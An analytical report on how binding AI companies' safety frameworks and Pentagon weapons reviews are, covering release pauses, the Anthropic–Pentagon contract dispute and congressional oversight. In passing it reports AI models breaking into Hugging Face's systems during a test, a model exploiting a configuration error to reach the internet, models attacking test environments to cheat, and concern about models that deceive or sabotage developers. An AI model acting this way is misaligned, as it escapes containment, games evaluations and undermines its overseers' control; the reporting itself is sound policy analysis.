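AI companies disclose much more about their reviews than the Pentagon does about its own. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced stronger safeguards for particular models, kept one model from the general public and stopped some of their training. Google DeepMind has reported that some of its models reached its warning levels, but there is no public case of it holding a model back.

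A written rule forced a pause only if the company would have had to break or rewrite its framework to go ahead. Otherwise, its leaders chose to pause and could choose differently next time, so a pause alone doesn't show that a review is binding.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its third tier of safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one Anthropic test, people tried to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without the model's help averaged about 25% of the available points, and those with it averaged about 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had done so.

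Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Releasing Opus 4 with the old safeguards would have broken the policy, so this is a fairly clear case of a rule constraining a release. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with the old safeguards.

The rule changed how Anthropic released Opus 4 but is not known to have delayed it. The company added classifiers that block dangerous questions about weapons, and limited how much data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. It had been testing such classifiers in public since February, which suggests that the threshold influenced its work well before any model reached it. But the change to its theft standard eight days before the release made the rule somewhat easier to meet.

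### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI began preparing in June 2025 for models that might reach its High threshold in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its first model rated High for hacking followed in February 2026.

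In both cases OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, and there is no public sign that the rating held up a release.

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI's researchers then imitated an attacker by training the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, and the company released the original model on August 5.

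OpenAI seems to have chosen the delay, since no test result had ruled out the release. But a High rating on the test would have made publishing the weights very hard to justify, because most of OpenAI's safeguards work only while the model runs on OpenAI's computers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

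Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for hacking, so the company could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing a threshold for that danger. Its leaders chose not to. This is probably the best example of what discretion can do, because a company that followed only its listed thresholds would have missed the most obvious risk of its newest model.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model and were meant to keep the riskiest of the new abilities from ordinary customers. The restriction had given defenders about two months with those abilities before a comparable model went on general sale. No published rule had set the length of that period or how good the safeguards had to be before it ended.

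### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

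On August 6, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Almost two weeks later, a significant number of these jobs were still paused. The company moved safety and alignment research to new, more secure systems first.

The two sets of pauses overlapped but had different reasons. The pauses for Astra followed the framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The rule refers to a model that "reaches" the threshold, but OpenAI applied it as a precaution before it was sure Astra had done so. OpenAI said the two-week pause after the break-in was to give it time to harden its research systems. That pause did not depend on any model crossing a threshold, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went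 beyond the existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023.

The break-in exposed a gap in a system built around release. OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its paying customers' models than on its own experiments. It later tested the customer safeguards in place at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. Its monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

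OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical rating and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Only 25 days earlier, it had told the public that it could not rule out the rating. It promised to publish the detailed test results at launch, so outsiders had little chance to dispute the decision beforehand.

The figures it did publish were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. In other tests, modeled on the break-in, researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

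Neither result was enough to determine whether the risk was "sufficiently minimized." About one in twelve of the jailbreak requests still got past the model's own refusals, although classifiers and account monitoring might have stopped them. Astra's perfect score on the cheating test is also less reassuring if the model recognized that it was being tested, which OpenAI says its newer models can often do.

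OpenAI's customers and researchers noticed the gate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Monitoring added roughly a fifth to the computing power the monitored models needed. These burdens are decent evidence that the Critical rule changed something, even though OpenAI decided when it had done enough and has since released the model.

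### Eleven days in September

On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported the pause within about a week. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had also resumed internal use of its most advanced systems.

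A procedure that OpenAI had described in August applied to the first few hours. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of an important security boundary was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The September alert called for this response, but the company had no way to carry it out quickly enough.

That procedure covered only the activity that caused the alert. Stopping all training of the most capable models for 11 days went well beyond it, so the longer pause was the leaders' decision. The decision was sensible, since another run might have found the same error. But a company under more pressure could have stopped one run, fixed the error and kept training everything else without violating its published framework.

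### Anthropic's two pauses in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two pauses in his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some news reports treated them as one. Anthropic has suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

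The release pause depends on a condition and has no set end date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says it is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The company has not said what score the filters must reach. In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so releasing a more capable model with inadequate filters might have broken that promise. But according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presented the pause as one of several voluntary steps.

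Some employees might have wanted a pause anyway. Six days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubted they could safely release some of their models. More than two dozen sources told her that AI's power was dangerously outpacing people's ability to control it. Whether these doubts influenced Amodei is unknown.

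Amodei was more explicit about the pretraining delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time, and it wanted six weeks to work on both. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He didn't claim that Anthropic had never had an incident, and Axios had reported in August that the company found evidence of its own models breaking into real systems during tests.

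The framework did not require this delay, and nine months earlier Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It could also start on time with the work half finished, because it has not published the standard the new model must meet.

The announcement did Anthropic no obvious harm with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can move for many reasons, but a jump that large would be surprising if investors had expected the delay to lose Anthropic its lead.

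Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about whether the delay was real. One suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. A third pointed to sacrifices beyond the delay, including the transfer of many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is no evidence for it. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision could check this suspicion.

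### What a six-week delay postpones

Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because the delay does not stop research. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods, helped by the models they already have, and use what they find when pretraining starts. On these figures, a delay of two or three weeks sets progress back by one day.

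Lifland's estimate is a fair answer to Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" in a close race, but a less complete answer to his reason for the delay, which was to protect the model from thieves and improve its alignment. If Anthropic uses the time well, the next model could be much safer even though it arrives almost as early. The estimate doesn't measure that benefit, and Anthropic hasn't yet given outsiders a way to measure it.

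A smaller commitment in the same essay may slow progress more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not an independent check.

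Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous level. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the delays would total 84 days.

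These figures come from models of something that hasn't happened, and the modelers admit that the uncertainty is large. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. A short wait that Anthropic repeats for every model seems to slow capabilities more than a single longer delay in pretraining, but it is easier to drop because Anthropic has called it an experiment.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing despite near-term sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't. The Mythos restriction supports Amodei's claim, since Anthropic could have sold that model widely. The pretraining delay will be better evidence if Anthropic extends it when a competitor is about to overtake it.

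### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders can't easily check a gate if the company releases the model before publishing its safety report. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It published a short model card describing the model and its tests about three weeks after the launch.

That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had earlier said that the first version was experimental and that it would release documentation when the model became generally available. That explanation is weak because anyone could already use the model for free, and a harmful answer does the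 same damage whether or not the model is labeled experimental.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. This may have been right, since OpenAI already sold stronger models, but the company alone decided what counted as frontier.

In an earlier case, OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o, but the testing was rushed. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The tests may have been good enough, but such a short review would have had trouble stopping a launch that was already planned.

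### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The most specific accusation that a company broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. It was OpenAI's first model rated High for hacking. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards its framework requires at that level, and had therefore also broken California's AI law.

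The dispute was about protection against the model itself, not malicious users. The Midas Project read OpenAI's wording to mean that a High rating for hacking was enough to require safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model with High hacking ability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy and was confident it had complied with the law.

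OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that needs constant direction has fewer chances to commit sabotage. But a reader of the framework could not have known that this extra condition applied. If OpenAI had clarified the text before the release, critics could have debated whether the condition was wise. Instead, it explained the condition afterward, so the company that wrote the unclear rule also decided whether it had followed it.

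Five months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that the kind of safeguard in dispute deserved more attention than OpenAI was giving it. It does not prove that the February release violated anything, because it involved different models and an internal test.

### Independent scores

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

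The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A company that scored zero may therefore still be protecting its weights, but the public has no basis for believing that it is keeping its commitment.

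The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) each received a C+ and Google DeepMind (2.08) received a C, on a scale where 4 is an A. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people.

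Neither project directly tested whether a gate would stop a dangerous release. A company can earn points for publishing a framework, naming a responsible officer and issuing reports on time, and still release a dangerous model after a review that followed every step. Both sets of scores also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. OpenAI's score of 83% is therefore consistent with the weaknesses the company found in its own research systems the following summer.

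### Rules and choices compared

The written thresholds have mostly determined which safeguards a model needs. In the clearest examples, Opus 4 and Astra, the company released the model once it had judged its own safeguards good enough. Longer or broader stops came mainly from decisions that no threshold required. No company is publicly known to have permanently abandoned a model because it failed a written test.

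This is partly how the frameworks are supposed to work. A threshold that makes a company prepare better safeguards in advance has succeeded, even if the release isn't delayed. But such a success provides little evidence about the harder case, in which the safeguards are still inadequate on the planned release date and the company's leaders want to go ahead.

The leaders' discretion has covered dangers that the written rules missed, including Mythos Preview's hacking ability. That discretion may also make the record look better than it is, because companies announce the pauses they take but don't have to announce those they considered and rejected. A developer that ignores a clear threshold in its own published gate can be embarrassed, and that threat seems to have some effect. The threat is much less effective when the company can reinterpret the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex,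 or when the only standard is whether the company is satisfied.

| Case | Trigger | Rule or discretion | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons | Rule | No known delay | Release with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, July 2025 | Altman wanted more safety tests | Discretion | About three and a half weeks | Release after the model tested below High |
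| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High rating for hacking | Rule, with its meaning in dispute | No known delay | Release, then an alleged breach |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Discretion | About two months before a similar model's general release | Access for selected organizations only |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Mostly discretion | Two weeks for some training, until August 28 for the largest run | Training resumed under tighter controls |
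| Astra, August 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | Rule, with discretion over what was enough | Several weeks | Release with limited access to hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access | Discretion, beyond a rule to stop the flagged activity | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | Filters against misuse needed improvement | Mainly discretion | No end date | Still paused in early December |
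| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Leaders wanted better security and alignment | Discretion | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

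## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Besides holding back its own models through pauses, Anthropic tried in early 2026 to limit what the US military could do with models it had already delivered. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses."

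According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use had always included both restrictions. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

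### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

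Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

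The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning, Undersecretary Emil Michael, whose memo had just called Anthropic a "hostile party," emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
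|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law that began in 2010 | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the label, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | April 8: leaves the label in force during the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| What the risk must involve | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive |

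The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision undid the March injunction. This seems mistaken, because the two rulings concerned different labels, and the government was still complying with the injunction in August. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the rulings let Anthropic work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and let defense contractors use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

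In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit sided with the military after weighing one company's financial loss against forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. The court did not decide whether the label was lawful.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its models.

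Four weeks later, the appeals court upheld the other label. The majority thought the department could reasonably see a risk in Anthropic shaping Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that motives did not matter under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

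The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk," because the laws define it differently, but they conflict on why the government acted. The appeals court found that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin found that the company's public statements were a substantial part of the reason. Lin's evidence is strong. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen, and Hegseth announced the label before his staff had written the assessment meant to justify it.

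On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Unless the court steps in, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in military work.

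### Who should decide

The department held that the government decides which lawful uses it makes of the products it buys, and that its directive on autonomous weapons already governs autonomy. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. This rules out less than it seems to, because a commander's decision to launch the weapon could count as human involvement.

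The democratic argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a military with dozens of software suppliers would find it very hard to plan around each one's private rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

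Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and it was one, but a commander who has to call a supplier during an operation would reasonably feel that the supplier had a say in it.

Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the department, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its objection to autonomous weapons was practical. Amodei said they might prove critical to national defense, but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Better models could remove that objection, but not the one to surveillance, which was mainly that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

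The directive's tests and senior review are also supposed to establish reliability. Anthropic could have supplied Claude along with a warning and let the three officials decide whether a particular weapon worked. It had some reason not to, since the review has no pass mark and the deputy secretary can waive it. But Anthropic's restriction would have applied even to a weapon that tested extremely well. A contract that allowed such a weapon once it met an agreed error rate would have addressed both problems.

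The answer made little immediate practical difference. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon.

### The contract as a gate

Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out, yet it spent months trying to remove them, which suggests that its officials expected to follow whatever they signed.

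OpenAI's arrangement has looser wording than Anthropic's but better means of enforcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes models that run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and can update, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company can therefore detect and block at least some forbidden uses.

The contract terms that OpenAI published forbid less than its stated principles do. OpenAI says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract allows all lawful purposes, and it bars using the technology to direct such weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control." The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment, which the US government does not treat as the same as human control. On a plain reading, the clause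 may forbid almost nothing that the directive allows.

The contract cites the directive ("dtd 25 January 2023") only for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous, realistic testing before deployment. The published terms don't mention the three officials' approval.

The date matters because the White House has ordered a new version of the directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the military must keep to those standards even if the policies change. The date supports this reading for testing, so OpenAI could insist on the old tests if a new directive allowed lighter ones. The clause on human control has no date, so the department could argue that "policy" means whatever policy is in force when it uses the model. If the new directive abolished the senior review, OpenAI would have trouble showing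 that the contract had preserved it, unless the contract's unpublished parts help.

If the Army wanted a frontier model to direct a group of its hypothetical tank-hunting drones, Anthropic's terms would forbid it. OpenAI's terms would seem to allow it after realistic testing, though the company's safety software might block the task. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because the models would have to run on the weapon itself. This is a good argument about a drone that has lost its radio link, but not about command software that sends the drones orders while the link works.

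Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had not released the contract itself. In September it published a document, obtained through a public records lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." An OpenAI spokesperson said this was an early draft and that the company had rejected the language. The Intercept replied that it had requested only final contracts and that none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Whether the final contract includes this language matters because a model's refusals are part of the protection OpenAI says it kept.

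### No switch for the seller

In its June memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House told agencies that their AI contracts must ensure that neither suppliers nor enemies have the "capability" to block, disable, weaken or substantially change an AI system used for national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

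The rule makes sense because a manufacturer could otherwise turn off a weapon in the middle of a battle, and so could an enemy who broke into the manufacturer's systems. Taken literally, though, the rule would also prevent a supplier from repairing a dangerous fault. Agencies will presumably let suppliers make changes that the government has approved.

The rule is aimed at a power that Anthropic doesn't seem to have had. In its filings, the government retreated from the claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, and focused on what it might build into the next version. OpenAI does have such a power, because it runs the models in the cloud and can update the software that blocks requests. If the department applied the rule strictly, OpenAI would have to give up the controls that it says make its limits enforceable, and would be left with only a written promise,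 as Anthropic was.

This rule alone may not forbid written restrictions on use, because a written restriction is not a "capability" to disable anything. But the memorandum also orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly go against its policies, and Crowell & Moring expects that order to affect companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

### What a refusal can achieve

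Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it thought unsafe, but didn't prevent the military from pursuing those uses. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and the department signed with one of them within three days. A seller's refusal stops a project only if the buyer can't get something similar elsewhere. In the senior review, by contrast, one official's refusal blocks a weapon regardless of who makes it, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

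The six-month phase-out shows that replacing Claude took time. In April, Anthropic also had a model that was harder to replace, Claude Mythos Preview, which had exceptional hacking ability. Weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports cited by Lin. Lin's injunction made this legally easier, but the officials evidently also wanted the model.

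However, having no rival may not protect a seller from the government. An ordinary customer with no alternative has to negotiate, but the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, and the more it needs a model, the more tempting that threat becomes. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to remove such limits.

Anthropic could afford to refuse, though it estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It also gained some customers. The appeals court quoted Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store. A small drone-software firm whose main customer was the Pentagon would probably have given in by the deadline.

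Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a supply-chain risk. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the department broke the terms. After the September ruling, it would have to consider whether the department would respond by giving it the same label.

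## Who outside can enforce the rules

Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to limits through a contract and lost the customer. Legislatures, regulators and courts have stronger powers. Depending on the law, they may be able to see what an organization did, punish it for breaking a rule, or block a weapon or model. In the United States, outsiders have little power to block either.

### Orders within the Pentagon

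The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons is an order from the deputy secretary to the rest of the department. An officer who knowingly fielded a weapon without the required approvals could lose a command and might face a court-martial for disobeying a regulation. But the directive sets no penalties of its own, and the people who could punish the officer work for the secretary of defense. If the secretary wanted the weapon, those people would have little reason to act.

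The directive gives nobody outside the department a right to sue, and other laws block claims by most of the people who might want to. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members generally can't claim damages from the government for injuries that arise from their service. A soldier injured by an autonomous drone therefore couldn't win compensation by showing that senior officials never approved it. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law for suing the government over accidents, excludes claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat, so most civilian victims would be unable to sue under it.

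Congress has more influence. Its defense committees receive notices of waivers and yearly reports on the reviews, and they can question officials. They can't veto a weapon under the directive, but Congress can refuse to pay for it. A budget law could bar the Pentagon from spending money to field a particular drone until the three officials had approved it. Doing so anyway would be illegal, and the secretary couldn't remove the condition by rewriting the directive.

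### A test that Congress made compulsory

One military approval step already has this kind of protection. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code bars a major weapons program from going beyond "low-rate initial production," the early batches that supply test weapons and get the factory running, until initial operational testing is complete. The director of operational testing must approve the test plan, then report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Defense Department can't make its final decision on full-rate production until Congress's defense committees have that report.

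The F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons program, shows how much outside enforcement can achieve. The Pentagon had planned to approve full-rate production in 2019, but the operational tests included simulated missions against modern air defenses, and the simulator wasn't ready. Pilots finished those missions in September 2023, and the department approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years late. If the rule had been only an internal policy, the department might well have dropped it rather than accept such a long delay.

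By then, however, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s to American and allied forces, all under low-rate production, and some had already flown in combat. The law ensured that the test took place, but it didn't stop forces from using the aircraft before testing was finished, because it restricts the rate of production and not fielding. It also requires the director to report before the department decides, but the department can go ahead after an unfavorable report.

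Bad test results can still end a program. The Army's Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun with a radar and computer that were supposed to help its crew find and hit aircraft. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in August 1985 after disappointing operational tests, by which time the program had cost about $1.8 billion. The law didn't require him to cancel it, but the tests had given him and the program's critics in Congress evidence that was hard to dismiss.

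A statute like this would be less useful for small drones. A program's cost largely determines whether it counts as major, so the hypothetical tank-hunting drone might never be expensive enough to qualify, however dangerous its software. Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on what it does, which is a better test for autonomous weapons.

### One signature in place of three

A U.S. Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed would put a version of the senior review into law. It copies much of the directive's text but changes who decides. The undersecretary for research and engineering would verify a weapon before development and again before fielding, and would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only for the second verification. The undersecretary for policy, the most detached of the current signers, would have no part in either verification.

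This would be a considerable loss, because Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, could alone approve a weapon that any of three officials can now block. The department could keep requiring three signatures as policy, but the law wouldn't require them.

In other ways the bill is stricter than the directive:

- The first review would come before prototyping, which the directive leaves unregulated.
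- Each verification would last three years, after which the weapon would need another. The directive's approvals have no expiry date.
- The review would cover other military AI as well as weapons, so it might reach the planning software that proposes targets.
- The director of operational testing would have to "ensure" that every covered system works as expected against an adaptive enemy, whatever its cost or purchasing route.

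The last of these restores wording that the Pentagon weakened to "sufficient confidence" in 2023. It would also give the shrunken test office much more work. A legal duty is of limited use if the office lacks the resources to carry it out, and the Senate bill would be more convincing if it set a minimum number of testers.

The bill's exceptions are loose in places. The directive exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or overwhelming attacks only if they defend a crewed platform or an occupied base. The bill drops that condition. It also exempts such weapons from its entire policy, including the requirement for human judgment, whereas the directive exempts them only from the senior review. The bill's list of exceptions also includes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," so a lawyer could argue that the planning software is exempt after all.

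A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified too. That makes sense for a drone with a new battery, but when a drone gets its twentieth software update, the service would again have a reason to call the change small. The three-year limit would at least require another review eventually.

### What the two defense bills contain

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its defense bill for fiscal 2027, with the Republican majority's agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version would codify the existing review, so the number of required signatures is one detail to check in any final text. The committee also tried to specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic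 it used to select targets.

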